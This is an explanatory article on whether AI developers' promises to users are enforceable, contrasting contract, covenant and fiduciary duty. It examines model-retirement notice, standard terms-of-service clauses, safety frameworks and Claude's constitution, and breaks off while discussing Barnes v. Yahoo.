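# Enforceable and trust-based obligations of AI developers to users

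## What is the difference between a contract, a covenant and a fiduciary duty?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many promises about how they will treat people. Some are in the terms of service, the standard contract a user accepts to use a product. Others are in safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and they make pledges to governments.

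Lawyers and ethicists disagree about what kind of obligation an AI developer's promises to users should create. Some think the promises should be contract terms, specific enough for a user to take to court. Others think a company with so much influence over its users owes them something broader, closer to what a trustee owes the beneficiaries of a trust or a lawyer owes a client. They sometimes call this broader obligation a fiduciary duty and sometimes a covenant, but the two are different, and which one it is determines whether anyone can enforce it.

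Two companies may be responsible for one AI product. The developer trains the model and controls how it behaves and changes, and the deployer offers the product to users. Often one company does both, but a user may well have an agreement with a deployer and none with the developer.

### Contract

A contract is an exchange of promises whose terms a court will enforce between the parties. American courts list its elements slightly differently. The shortest list in FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an extract from a legal encyclopedia, has only offer, acceptance and consideration, while others add the legal capacity to make a contract, or a lawful purpose. An offer is a proposal that becomes a deal if the other side agrees to it, and acceptance is that agreement. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in return. If an aunt promises her nephew a car and asks for nothing back, there is no consideration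 and, as a rule, no contract.

The terms must also be definite. According to Albert's *Elements of Contract Formation in 50 States (Plus D.C.)*, a California court will enforce a contract if it can work out from the terms what each party had to do and whether they did it. "We will give 60 days' notice" easily meets that standard, but "We will act responsibly" probably doesn't.

When someone breaks a contract, the usual remedy is damages: enough money to leave the injured party as well off as if the promise had been kept. American law students learn this from *Hawkins v. McGee*, a 1929 New Hampshire case that Wilson summarises in *Contracts Cases*. A surgeon grafted skin from a patient's chest onto his scarred palm, having allegedly guaranteed "a hundred percent good hand". The operation went badly. The court set the damages at the difference in value between the hand the surgeon had promised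 and the hand the patient now had, and held that the trial judge should not have let the jury count the pain of the operation. The damages depended on what the surgeon had promised, not on whether he had been careful or had put his patient first.

### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another person's benefit. It falls on people who have discretion over that person's interests, and it can require things they never promised, as it does of a surgeon treating a patient. Ethics Unwrapped's *Fiduciary Duty*, a university glossary, gives the standard examples of a trustee managing property for beneficiaries, a lawyer acting for a client and a doctor treating a patient. In each case one person makes decisions that affect another, who often lacks the knowledge to check them. A client, for example, cannot easily tell whether her lawyer's advice to settle is good or just convenient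 for the lawyer. *The fiduciary obligation of the physician-researcher in phase IV trials*, an article on drug research, uses this imbalance to distinguish fiduciary duty from contract. The parties to a contract count as independent of each other, whereas a fiduciary holds power that someone else has handed over so that the fiduciary can perform a particular service.

Courts usually divide what a fiduciary owes into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Cooley GO's *Fiduciary Duties*, a law firm's glossary, describes both for company directors. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interest above their own when the two conflict. The duty of care requires them to decide on adequate information and in the good-faith belief that the decision is best for the company. Directors who breach these duties may be personally liable.

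Neither duty is limited to a list of specified acts. A trustee who sells the trust's house cheaply to her own brother cannot defend herself by pointing out that the trust deed doesn't mention sales to relatives. The remedies are also wider, because besides compensation for loss, a court can order disgorgement, which takes away the wrongdoer's gain regardless of what the victim lost. If a trustee takes a secret commission on a sale, the beneficiaries can claim it even if the sale made the trust money.

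This breadth makes the idea of a fiduciary duty vague. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in a standard textbook of medical ethics, call the physician "a trustee for the patient's medical welfare". *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* quotes the line but objects that it is hard to derive specific ethical instructions from so broad an idea. The duties also vary by occupation. Lawyers are fiduciaries, but Luban argues in *Fiduciary Legal Ethics, Zeal, and Moral Activism* that the requirements of their professional codes do not exactly match those of trust, agency or corporate law. Calling a new kind of company a fiduciary would therefore leave much about its duties unsettled. Some scholars even hold that fiduciary duties are only contract terms that the parties left unwritten.

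### The two meanings of covenant

In contract drafting, a covenant is a promise to take, or not to take, a specified action. Lumen Learning's *Parts of a Contract* advises drafters to settle who, what, when, where, how and how much before they write one.

Lawyers use "covenant" in an exact sense, to mean a contract term like any other, which a court will enforce. Suppose a building contract requires the contractor to give notice before claiming extra money, and the notice comes late. If the notice clause is a condition, the contractor can lose the whole claim. California courts can read the clause as a covenant instead, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) explains, and then the contractor keeps the claim and the owner deducts whatever loss the lateness caused.

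In ethics, a covenant is close to the reverse, a lasting commitment to another party's good that no list of terms can fully capture. The idea is biblical, and it entered professional ethics most famously through a 1975 essay by the Protestant bioethicist William F. May, "Code, Covenant, Contract, or Philanthropy". The title names four models of what a doctor owes a patient. Under a code, the doctor follows the profession's own rules; under philanthropy, he gives to people to whom he owes nothing; and under a contract, he sells a service. May preferred covenant, and CMDA Canada's *Covenant and Ethics* identifies gift-giving as the core of his version. Doctors receive gifts as well as give them, because the public helped pay for their training and patients let them practise as beginners.

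May did see advantages in contract. In his later book *The Physician's Covenant* (1983), quoted at length in Allegretti's *A Religious Perspective on Legal Practice and Ethics* (1998), he says that contract replaces blind trust with informed consent, gives both sides recourse to law, and makes self-interest explicit. He objects to professionals who think only in contractual terms. A doctor who thinks this way does only what the fee covers, and becomes "too grudging, too calculating". Mitchell (2020), in *Medicine: Contract or Covenant?*, adds that the same doctor can also provide too much care, ordering tests the patient does not need for fear of a lawsuit.

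Allegretti, who applies the argument to lawyers, criticises the contract model as a mindset and does not equate it with contract law. American courts read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract, so a party that keeps to the letter of a deal but defeats its purpose can still lose in court. May's criticism is therefore a much stronger argument against treating a contract as the whole of what one owes than against having a contract.

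The rabbi Jonathan Sacks drew the contrast more broadly in *Faith and Fate* (2008), an address to the Anglican bishops' Lambeth Conference. He called a contract "a transaction", in which people pursuing their own interests make an exchange, and a covenant "a relationship", in which they pledge faithfulness to one another in order to do together what neither could do alone. His examples are marriages, families and congregations, so his version is an awkward fit for a company with millions of customers it has never met. Mitchell's version fits such a company better, because he takes covenants to suit unequal relationships, where one side has skill and the other has need.

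Courts do not enforce a covenant of this kind. The *Patient-Physician Covenant*, a statement of medical ethics, grounds medicine in "a covenant of trust" under which physicians must be competent and use their competence in the patient's best interests, which are very nearly the duties of care and loyalty. A patient could not sue on the statement, but she could sue on her doctor's legal duties, which impose many of the same requirements. Obligations based on trust can therefore be enforceable. A fiduciary duty rests on trust and is as open-ended as a covenant, but a judge can order a fiduciary who breaches it to pay.

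### Rules and standards

Judges can enforce a duty that doesn't list what it requires, as they already do in much of law. Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards, and Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains the distinction by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, as when they set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, a judge decides afterwards whether a particular driver's speed was reasonable.

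Drivers can look up a speed limit, and Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. But a limit also prohibits speeding that is harmless on an empty road and may allow driving at 50 in fog. A standard can deal with both cases, but everybody has to guess in advance how it will apply. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates the question of whether a law's content is decided before or after people act from the question of how detailed the law is.

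Contract terms tend to be rules that the parties wrote for themselves, and fiduciary duties tend to be standards, though a contract can also include a standard, such as "reasonable" notice. More importantly, the precision of an obligation doesn't determine whether it is enforceable. As Allegretti recounts, the American Bar Association's 1969 code for lawyers contained both binding Disciplinary Rules and unenforceable Ethical Considerations. The 1983 Model Rules dropped the Ethical Considerations but still require a lawyer to keep a client "reasonably informed", which is vague but binding. An AI company's web page may promise to do something within an exact number of days without legally binding the company to do it.

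### Users and the public

A user has an agreement with at least one company, the one whose terms she accepted, but the public has no such agreement. When an employer uses a model to screen CVs, the job applicants have accepted no terms from the developer and paid it nothing. The same is true of a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. In contract law, the applicants and the hospital are third parties and, with narrow exceptions, cannot sue on the agreement.

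Fiduciary law has more room for people who never signed an agreement. A grandchild, for example, can hold a trustee to account under a trust that her grandmother made. But the trustee knows who the grandchild is, whereas "the public" includes people who want opposite things from the same model, and it is hard to say what loyalty to all of them would mean.

An ethical covenant can cover more parties than a contract or a fiduciary duty. Sacks, for example, reads the covenant with Noah in Genesis as a covenant with all life on earth. But anyone outside the agreement who relies on a covenant alone can only try to persuade the parties to honor it.

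### One promise in four forms

Developers regularly withdraw old models, and people who have built on them or grown used to them have to switch to another model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*.

Suppose a developer promises 60 days' notice but gives only ten. One of its customers is a small firm that runs its customer service on the model. Another is a woman who has talked to the model every evening for a year. Their options depend on what kind of promise the developer made.

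| The promise as | Who can complain | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Customers whose agreement includes the promise | The term, the short notice, and a loss that the short notice caused | Money for that loss |
| Covenant (ethical sense) | Anyone to whom the developer committed itself, and anyone who speaks up for them | Nothing in court; they must persuade others that the developer broke faith | An apology or a change of course, if the developer is willing |
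| Fiduciary duty | The users whose interests the developer had in its hands | That the developer was their fiduciary, and that it acted disloyally or carelessly | Compensation, or the developer's gain |
| Mere announcement | Anyone, though the announcement alone gives nobody a legal claim | For a legal claim, something extra, such as reasonable reliance or deception | Often nothing |

Under the contract, the firm can claim the profit it lost because the notice was too short. If moving to another model takes 42 days, 60 days' notice would have left no gap in service, but ten days' notice leaves a gap of 32 days. If the firm loses $250 of profit a day, its claim is for $8,000. It cannot add the cost of the move itself, which it would have paid in any case. The woman may recover part of a subscription fee, but courts seldom award damages for distress over a broken contract or order a company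 to keep a service running.

If the developer were a fiduciary, the 60-day figure would matter much less. If it withdrew the model early to push customers onto a more expensive one, a court could find that it had put its own interest first and take away its profit from the forced upgrades, even if the customer firm had lost little. For some users, even 60 days might be too short. But ten days might be proper if the developer had discovered that the model was giving users dangerous medical advice, since another 50 days of it would have harmed them. The same ten days would breach a contract term that had no exception for emergencies, so fiduciary duty is sometimes more lenient than contract.

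A developer that regarded its promise as a covenant would treat 60 days as a minimum and ask what else the people losing the model needed. Anthropic shows traces of this attitude in its help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, where it recognises that the experience of one particular model is "intrinsically important to many users" and says that it aims to make past models publicly available again "someday". That aim may be sincere, but it has no date, and the woman in the example could not sue to enforce it.

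A mere announcement is the weakest form. Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcement* reprints the legal historian P. S. Atiyah's account of when promises bind, which begins with promises that somebody has paid for. Nobody has paid for a notice that appears on a web page but in no agreement. A customer who reasonably relied on the notice might invoke promissory estoppel, which can enforce a promise without a bargain. A consumer regulator might treat it as deceptive if it was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. If neither applies, the company can edit the page. An apparently older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* sets the notice at six months or more, about three times the present figure, and adds a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after each model's launch.

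Even a firm contract term protects the customer only against the company that agreed to it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model, though it may adjust this to fit the schedules of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic advises customers who use a cloud platform to check which retirement dates apply to them. If the small firm in the example had used its model through such a host, the notice period in its own contract might be 14 days, regardless of what the developer had announced publicly.

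## What do AI companies promise users in their terms of service?

The terms of service are the one document that is clearly a contract between an AI company and its users. People accept them by creating an account or using the product, and American courts routinely enforce agreements that people accept by clicking a button. Hardly anyone reads them first. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

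### Promises a user could enforce

The large developers make some firm promises in their consumer terms, mostly about money and property. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals outside most of Europe, subscribers get at least 30 days' notice of a price rise or of any change to the terms that would materially harm them. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it will give advance notice, though the terms don't specify how much, and refund whatever a subscriber has prepaid. It also gives users any rights it has in the model's output. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are similar on price rises and output. Anthropic also gives a partial refund if it ends a subscription bought on its website, unless it does so because of the user's misconduct or a legal requirement. Most of these promises are definite enough to enforce.

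Neither company promises anything comparable about how its models will behave. OpenAI says in its terms that it is "constantly working" to make its services safer and more accurate, and that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic describes itself as "an AI safety and research company". These statements are part of the contract but are probably too vague to enforce.

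Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its consumer terms don't include that commitment. In those terms, it reserves the right to change, suspend or discontinue its services "at any time without notice" and disclaims liability for doing so. It says only that it will "strive" to give reasonable notice when it stops offering a service. If these terms applied to the woman who talked to a model every evening, she would probably have no contract claim when it disappeared after ten days.

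Other chatbot companies are just as reluctant to promise a particular product. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of six services as they apply to consumers in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They archived the documents on 6 November 2025. Two people separately annotated each service's terms using a codebook of 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped resolve their disagreements.

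None of the six companies described the specific features a user would get or gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All six promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but they kept the right to change the service itself without warning. A company could therefore replace a model with a worse one without changing the contract. Developers do publish measurements of model performance, but Pandit and colleagues point out that ordinary consumers can't reasonably be expected to find and use technical documents outside the terms.

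### What the standard clauses take away

Newman and Sawicki, two American law professors, studied a much wider range of products. They combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Removing duplicates and products that didn't fit the study left 86 tools, including chatbots, image editors and music generators. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two people reviewed each set.

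| Clause | Effect on the user | Share of the 86 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty exclusion | Removes or limits guarantees about the product | 97.7% |
| Excluded types of damages | Rules out compensation for certain losses, such as lost profits | 96.5% |
| Provider-only modification | Lets the company, but not the user, change the terms | 88.4% |
| Negligence waiver | Gives up claims that the company was careless | 84.9% |
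| Damages cap | Limits the total the company can owe | 83.7% |
| Merger clause | Keeps earlier or outside promises out of the contract | 67.4% |
| Arbitration | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator | 54.7% |
| Class waiver | Stops users from suing as a group | 51.2% |

The study weights a small photo editor and ChatGPT equally, so its percentages describe products rather than the average user's experience. Some of the terms have changed since 2025. But nearly every tool had several of these clauses, and their effect depends on how they combine.

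Warranty exclusions matter because the law can hold a seller to promises it never stated. American commercial law, for example, implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and a seller can usually exclude that promise by selling the goods "as is". OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their services "as is", and Anthropic adds "as available".

Google (2026) says its American terms, in force since 30 July, describe "what you can expect from us". Its promises seem to depend on where users live. Pandit and colleagues found that, of the six companies they studied, only Google did not offer its service "as is" to European consumers. ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, records a switch in May from "as is" to a promise of "reasonable skill and care". But the website had apparently moved from the American version of the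 terms to the Vietnamese one. If so, Google had not changed its policy and promises more in some countries than in others.

People can normally sue someone whose carelessness injured them, whether or not they had a contract. AI companies try to prevent such suits with negligence waivers, in which users agree that they use the product at their own risk. Some companies go further and disclaim all liability for anything that results from using it. Newman and Sawicki know of no earlier study that found waivers this broad, and consider it unclear whether courts will enforce them. It is also disputed whether standard wording could waive a fiduciary duty.

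A merger clause keeps promises the company made elsewhere out of the contract. Under OpenAI's clause, the terms contain "the entire agreement" with the user about its services, so a safety pledge on the company's blog is not a contract term, although it may still have some force under other areas of law.

The terms of 50 of the 86 tools (58.1%) contained all three of these clauses. Users of these tools give up guarantees that the law would otherwise imply, negligence claims, and promises made outside the terms. They keep only the rights that no contract can remove and the promises written in the terms, which the company can change in most cases.

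Companies differ a good deal in how they tell users about changes to their terms. Newman and Sawicki found that the terms for 47 tools required no meaningful notice, and that some companies only had to update the "last revised" date at the top of the page. Google gave more notice of its latest revision, sending an email dated 22 June, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), more than five weeks before the new terms took effect. Anthropic treats anyone who keeps using its services after it posts new consumer terms as having agreed to them. On its legal page, it offers to email people when it updates its commercial terms and several other policies, but not its consumer terms.

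### Responsibility for what the model produces

Most companies also make users responsible for the model's output. All six in the study by Pandit and colleagues did so, and all six could suspend or close the account of someone who broke the rules on content. Users control what they type but have much less control over the answer, which also depends on the training data, the company's filters and hidden instructions the company adds to each request. A user who gets an unlawful answer can do little except rephrase the question. Pandit and colleagues argue that these terms make users liable for something they have no practical way to prevent.

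That liability could be expensive. Of the 86 tools that Newman and Sawicki studied, 75 required the user to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses if somebody else sues it over what the user did. Only two, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, offered users any protection in return against copyright claims over output. American courts can award up to $30,000 for each copyrighted work, even if the infringement was not deliberate. If a jury ordered a company to pay $300,000 over ten images, the company could try to recover all of it from the user who asked for them.

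The two professors acknowledge that a company that sued its paying customers would soon lose some of them. But a bankrupt company has no customers to keep, so the trustee who collects its assets for the creditors might sue former users, and might even have a fiduciary duty to the creditors to do so.

OpenAI requires only businesses and organisations to indemnify it, so someone using ChatGPT privately doesn't have to. Anthropic's American consumer terms make no such exception for private users.

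### What a $5,000 loss is worth

Suppose a freelance translator has paid $20 a month for a chatbot for a year. The company shuts the service down overnight while she is in the middle of a large job, and she loses $5,000.

If the company is OpenAI, she has a good argument that it broke its promise of advance notice. If the $5,000 is lost profit from a client who cancelled, OpenAI's terms exclude liability for it. If she spent the money on hiring someone to finish the job, she can argue that this was a direct loss, which the terms don't exclude. Even then, the terms cap OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and what she paid in the previous 12 months, so she can recover at most $240 of the $5,000.

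She would have trouble showing that Anthropic breached its terms at all, because they allow it to discontinue the service without notice. The terms also exclude all damages, including direct damages. They cap liability at the greater of $100 and six months' payments, but the cap would matter mainly if a court refused to enforce that exclusion. She could then get up to $120, the amount she paid over six months.

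Google's US terms set a slightly higher cap on its liability, the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas, which does not always quote companies' terms exactly. ConductAtlas also reports that Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence.

| Company | Most she could recover after 12 months at $20 | After 3 months at $20 | On a free plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $240 | $100 | $100 |
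| Anthropic | $120 | $100 | $100 |
| Google | $240 | $200 | $200 |

These figures assume she has a valid claim. If she had lost the $5,000 because the chatbot mistranslated a contract, her case would be weaker against any company that excluded warranties and negligence claims. OpenAI's users agree to check output for accuracy before using it, and Anthropic's agree not to rely on it without independent confirmation.

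Few lawyers would take a case worth $240, but 100,000 subscribers with such claims could together seek $24 million. OpenAI's class waiver prevents them from suing as a group, and its arbitration clause keeps most individual claims out of court. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50, so 100,000 claims would require at least 2,000 batches. Anthropic's American consumer terms require users to sue in San Francisco but contain no arbitration clause or class waiver. Anthropic's cap is lower, so 100,000 users with claims of $120 each would seek $12 million, but they could sue as a class and may have a better chance of collecting the money.

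Users can still opt out of arbitration with OpenAI within 30 days of opening an account. Anyone can also take an individual claim to small claims court, where $240 may be worth pursuing without a lawyer.

AI companies are less restrictive on arbitration than online businesses in general. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in the terms of 47 of 86 AI tools (55%). They compare their results with a survey of 100 firms in other industries, in which 66% of the terms required arbitration and 65% had class waivers. Of the 47 AI tools with arbitration clauses, 36 allowed some disputes to go to court, and only one explicitly put the costs of a dispute on users. About two thirds of the 86 tools let users own whatever copyright exists in the output.

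Not every company drafts its terms with care. The chatbot service Janitor AI specifies a court in "Netherlands County", California, which doesn't exist.

### Limits on standard terms

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which roughly means that it is extremely one-sided and the weaker party had no real chance to bargain over it. Consumers can usually show that they had no chance to bargain, because they have to accept the terms as written to sign up. Showing that a term is one-sided enough is much harder, and Newman and Sawicki call the test "a high hurdle to clear".

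Another limit is that a contract needs a real promise from both sides. A promise that a company can withdraw whenever it likes is illusory and doesn't count. In *Johnson v. Continental Finance* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a company's arbitration agreement was illusory and not binding because the company had kept the right to change its terms. Most American courts, however, enforce modification clauses, especially if the company has to give some notice. The 30 days' notice that OpenAI gives its users therefore also makes its terms more likely to be enforced.

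If a product is free, a damages cap equal to what the user paid would be zero. This is a weakness because American courts generally expect a sum fixed in advance to be a reasonable estimate of the likely loss. Newman and Sawicki suspect this is why 41 of the 72 tools with caps used a formula that combined the user's payments with a fixed amount, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Even an invalid clause can discourage people from making a claim. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, yet employers there kept putting them in contracts, and research suggests workers take such clauses seriously. AI companies often limit their liability only as far as the law permits, so each user has to find out how far that is. Newman and Sawicki therefore propose that legislators void the worst terms and penalise companies that keep using them.

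European law is stricter. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, adopted in 1993, covers terms that the consumer could not negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Unfair terms do not bind the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit the consumer's rights when the seller performs badly and those that let the seller change the product without a valid reason.

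Pandit and colleagues see both problems in the terms they studied, because the companies disclaimed responsibility for quality while keeping the right to alter the service. They call most of these clauses only "potentially unfair", since a company might have a valid reason for a change, such as fixing a security flaw. But they conclude that DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law to European users is unfair. A court could disagree with these readings, but a European consumer can challenge a clause for creating a significant imbalance, which is a much easier standard to meet than unconscionability.

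Companies write separate terms for Europe, partly for this reason. OpenAI has a different document for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In one version of Anthropic's consumer terms, the user contracts with an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland. The cap of $120 or $240 for an American user may therefore have little effect for a subscriber in Dublin.

### The case for standard terms

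Anthropic defends its liability limits in the terms themselves, calling them "essential" and stating that it "would not offer the services" on these terms without them. There is a serious argument for this claim, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. The translator's $5,000 loss equals 250 monthly payments, or almost 21 years of subscription fees. Anthropic also doesn't know what she uses the chatbot for. If it had to compensate every business loss, a subscriber who pays the same $20 for help with recipes would be helping to cover risks he didn't take.

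The strength of this argument depends on how often such losses happen. If one subscriber in 1,000 had a valid $5,000 claim each year, paying them all in full would cost $5 per subscriber, about 2% of a $240 annual fee. If it were one in 20, the cost would be $250, more than the fee itself. The developer can estimate the rate far better than its users can. Contract law also gives companies some protection without any special clause, because courts don't normally award damages for losses that nobody could have foreseen when the parties made the agreement.

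Merger and modification clauses need a different defence. Without a merger clause, an employee's careless remark might become a contract term for millions of people. Without a modification clause, a company might have to keep running an old version of its product for everyone who refused a change. A company could address both problems without the harshest wording by listing the outside documents that do bind it and giving users time to leave before a change takes effect.

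Not every company needs every clause. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to individuals without asking them to indemnify it, and Anthropic offers Claude without an arbitration clause.

### Business customers

AI companies make stronger promises to customers who pay more. OpenAI's *Business Terms* are a separate agreement for companies and for programmers who connect their own software to its models. In 2023, OpenAI offered to pay its customers' costs in copyright lawsuits, but Newman and Sawicki point out that this "Copyright Shield" protects only those business users, not ordinary subscribers. The same models produce the output for both groups, so the technology doesn't prevent OpenAI from making the promise to everyone.

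Business customers also get more detailed documents. Anthropic has a separate agreement for commercial customers on how it handles personal data. Google Cloud keeps a dated public log of changes to its business terms. In May 2026, for example, it clarified that a customer who uses an unfinished component within a finished service keeps Google's other commitments for that service.

Many of these agreements are still standard forms. A small firm that signs up online accepts OpenAI's business terms much as a consumer accepts the consumer terms. The largest customers can negotiate, though their contracts are usually private. Newman and Sawicki excluded four products for large organisations, including IBM Watson, from their sample because the companies behind them typically relied heavily on private documents.

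A customer with enough bargaining power can insist on a promise that is easy to check. Pandit and colleagues looked for such commitments, giving "99% uptime" as an example, and found none in the six sets of consumer terms. That promise would allow about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month, which either side could measure. A hospital or bank could also negotiate how much notice it gets before a model is retired, or how quickly the developer must report a dangerous fault. But the hospital's patients or the bank's customers, as third parties, could not normally enforce these promises.

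## Can safety promises made outside the terms be enforced?

AI developers make most of their safety promises in documents that no user signs, such as safety frameworks, descriptions of how their models should behave, and advertisements. Merger clauses usually keep these promises out of the contract. But a court can sometimes enforce a promise because somebody relied on it, and a regulator can pursue a company for misleading the public, whatever its contracts contain. People injured by a chatbot can also sue without pointing to any promise.

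### What developers promise, and to whom

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document of about 80 pages on the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and uses it in training, but several passages protect users. A deployer that builds a product on Claude may limit what the model does, but may not turn it against the product's users. Whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

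This is close to a duty of loyalty, except that Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave without promising users that Claude will. Its most direct promises in the document, such as to explain its reasoning and ask for feedback, are made to Claude, which cannot sue.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 for users, outside programmers and its own staff. It includes some rules that no deployer or user can override. Among other things, the model should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. But it has warned in the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it, so a user would struggle to argue that OpenAI had guaranteed any particular behaviour.

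| Document | Main audience | What the developer says it will do | What weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Claude | Train Claude to keep certain protections for users | It states aims, and Anthropic can revise it |
| Model Spec | Users, programmers, OpenAI's staff | Train models to follow published rules | OpenAI warns that its models don't fully follow them |
| Safety frameworks | The public, governments, the developer's staff | Test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards | The developer judges the results and can revise the policy |
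| White House pledges of July 2023 | The US government and the public | Test models for listed risks and report their limitations | Many of the pledges are vague or concern future plans |
| Marketing | Possible customers | Offer a safe, accurate or family-friendly product | Many claims are too general to test |

Critics object that the word "constitution" suggests more accountability than Anthropic accepts. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, point out that in a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, whereas Anthropic does all three. A public constitution also limits rulers to protect the people they rule, but Anthropic's gives users no rights against the company, which can rewrite it whenever it likes.

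Anthropic partly anticipated this objection. It acknowledges in the document that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, and says it means something closer to what "constitutes" Claude. Klaassen and Schroeder also credit Anthropic for stating openly that its own decisions prevail when its interests conflict with those of deployers or users over safety. Their criticism is strongest where a reader might mistake this openness for a limit on the company's power.

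A dispute with the US military showed that Anthropic's constitution did little to limit either party. The company's contracts prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The constitution didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic had already said that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The law professor Gilad Abiri concludes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the restrictions on the military were "contractual, not constitutional".

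Abiri's deeper complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic authorised its choice of values. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed no worse on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri argues that Anthropic ignored these lessons when it wrote the 2026 constitution. Public participation might make such a document more legitimate, but users would still need a court or another independent body to enforce it.

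### Public promises as contracts

A public announcement can be a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. It added that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won the £100 in court. The company had named a sum, asked for something in return and indicated that it meant to be bound.

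Many AI safety promises are puffery, the legal term for boasts too general for anyone to rely on. In *Newcal Industries v. Ikon Office Solution* (2008), a federal appeals court distinguished general, subjective claims about a product from claims about specific characteristics that someone could measure. By that test, OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is puffery. A statement that outside experts tested a particular model before its release would probably count as a specific, measurable claim.

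Consideration is another obstacle. A subscriber pays for access to a chatbot, and the company can argue that she gave nothing extra for the promises in its safety framework. If the company published the framework after she signed up, it is even harder for her to show that those promises were part of the bargain.

Courts reached mixed results when airline passengers tried to enforce privacy policies. Northwest Airlines had given passengers' data to NASA, despite a policy on its website about how it shared their data. In 2004, a federal judge in Minnesota held that broad statements of company policy generally don't create contracts, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read this one. The following year, a federal judge in New York was more willing to treat JetBlue's policy as a contract, but dismissed the case because the passengers had no loss that contract law could compensate.

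Employment law is more encouraging for users. In *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980), the Michigan Supreme Court held that an employer's written policies could bind it even if the employee had never negotiated them. It reasoned that the employer benefited from the loyalty such policies encouraged. An AI developer similarly gains customers' trust by publishing a safety framework. The analogy is imperfect because employers can usually avoid being bound by including a clear disclaimer, and developers already have merger clauses. No American court appears to have extended this reasoning to an AI safety framework.

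Even a user who overcame these obstacles would still have to prove a loss. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test to release a model before a rival does. The user has lost nothing a court can measure if nobody misuses the model, and if somebody does, most of the victims will be people who never used the model.

### Promises that someone relied on

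Promissory estoppel removes the need for consideration. Under the usual American rule, a court can enforce a promise if the company should reasonably have expected people to act on it, someone did act on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can also limit the remedy, often to what the person lost by relying on the promise.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot will alert parents if a child talks about self-harm. A mother reads this, links her son's account to hers and stops checking his phone, but the alerts never come. She has a reasonable argument for estoppel, because the promise is specific and the company wanted parents to act on it. A mother who never saw the advertisement has no such argument, even if her son suffers the same harm. Estoppel also doesn't normally help where a contract already covers the subject, so the company would point to any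 clause that let it change or withdraw features.

The leading case on online safety promises is *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2009. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began to approach her at work. Yahoo did nothing about her complaints until a local news programme was preparing a report. Yahoo's director of communications then phoned Barnes and said she would personally take the complaint to the department responsible, which would deal with it, but the profiles were still up about two months later.

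Yahoo relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. The court held that section 230 blocked Barnes's claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service it had taken on. Section 230 did not block her promissory estoppel claim, because that claim depended on Yahoo's own promise rather than its role as a publisher. The court did not decide whether Barnes should win. It warned that a general policy of monitoring content would not be enough to support such a claim, because the promise has to be as clear as a contractual offer.

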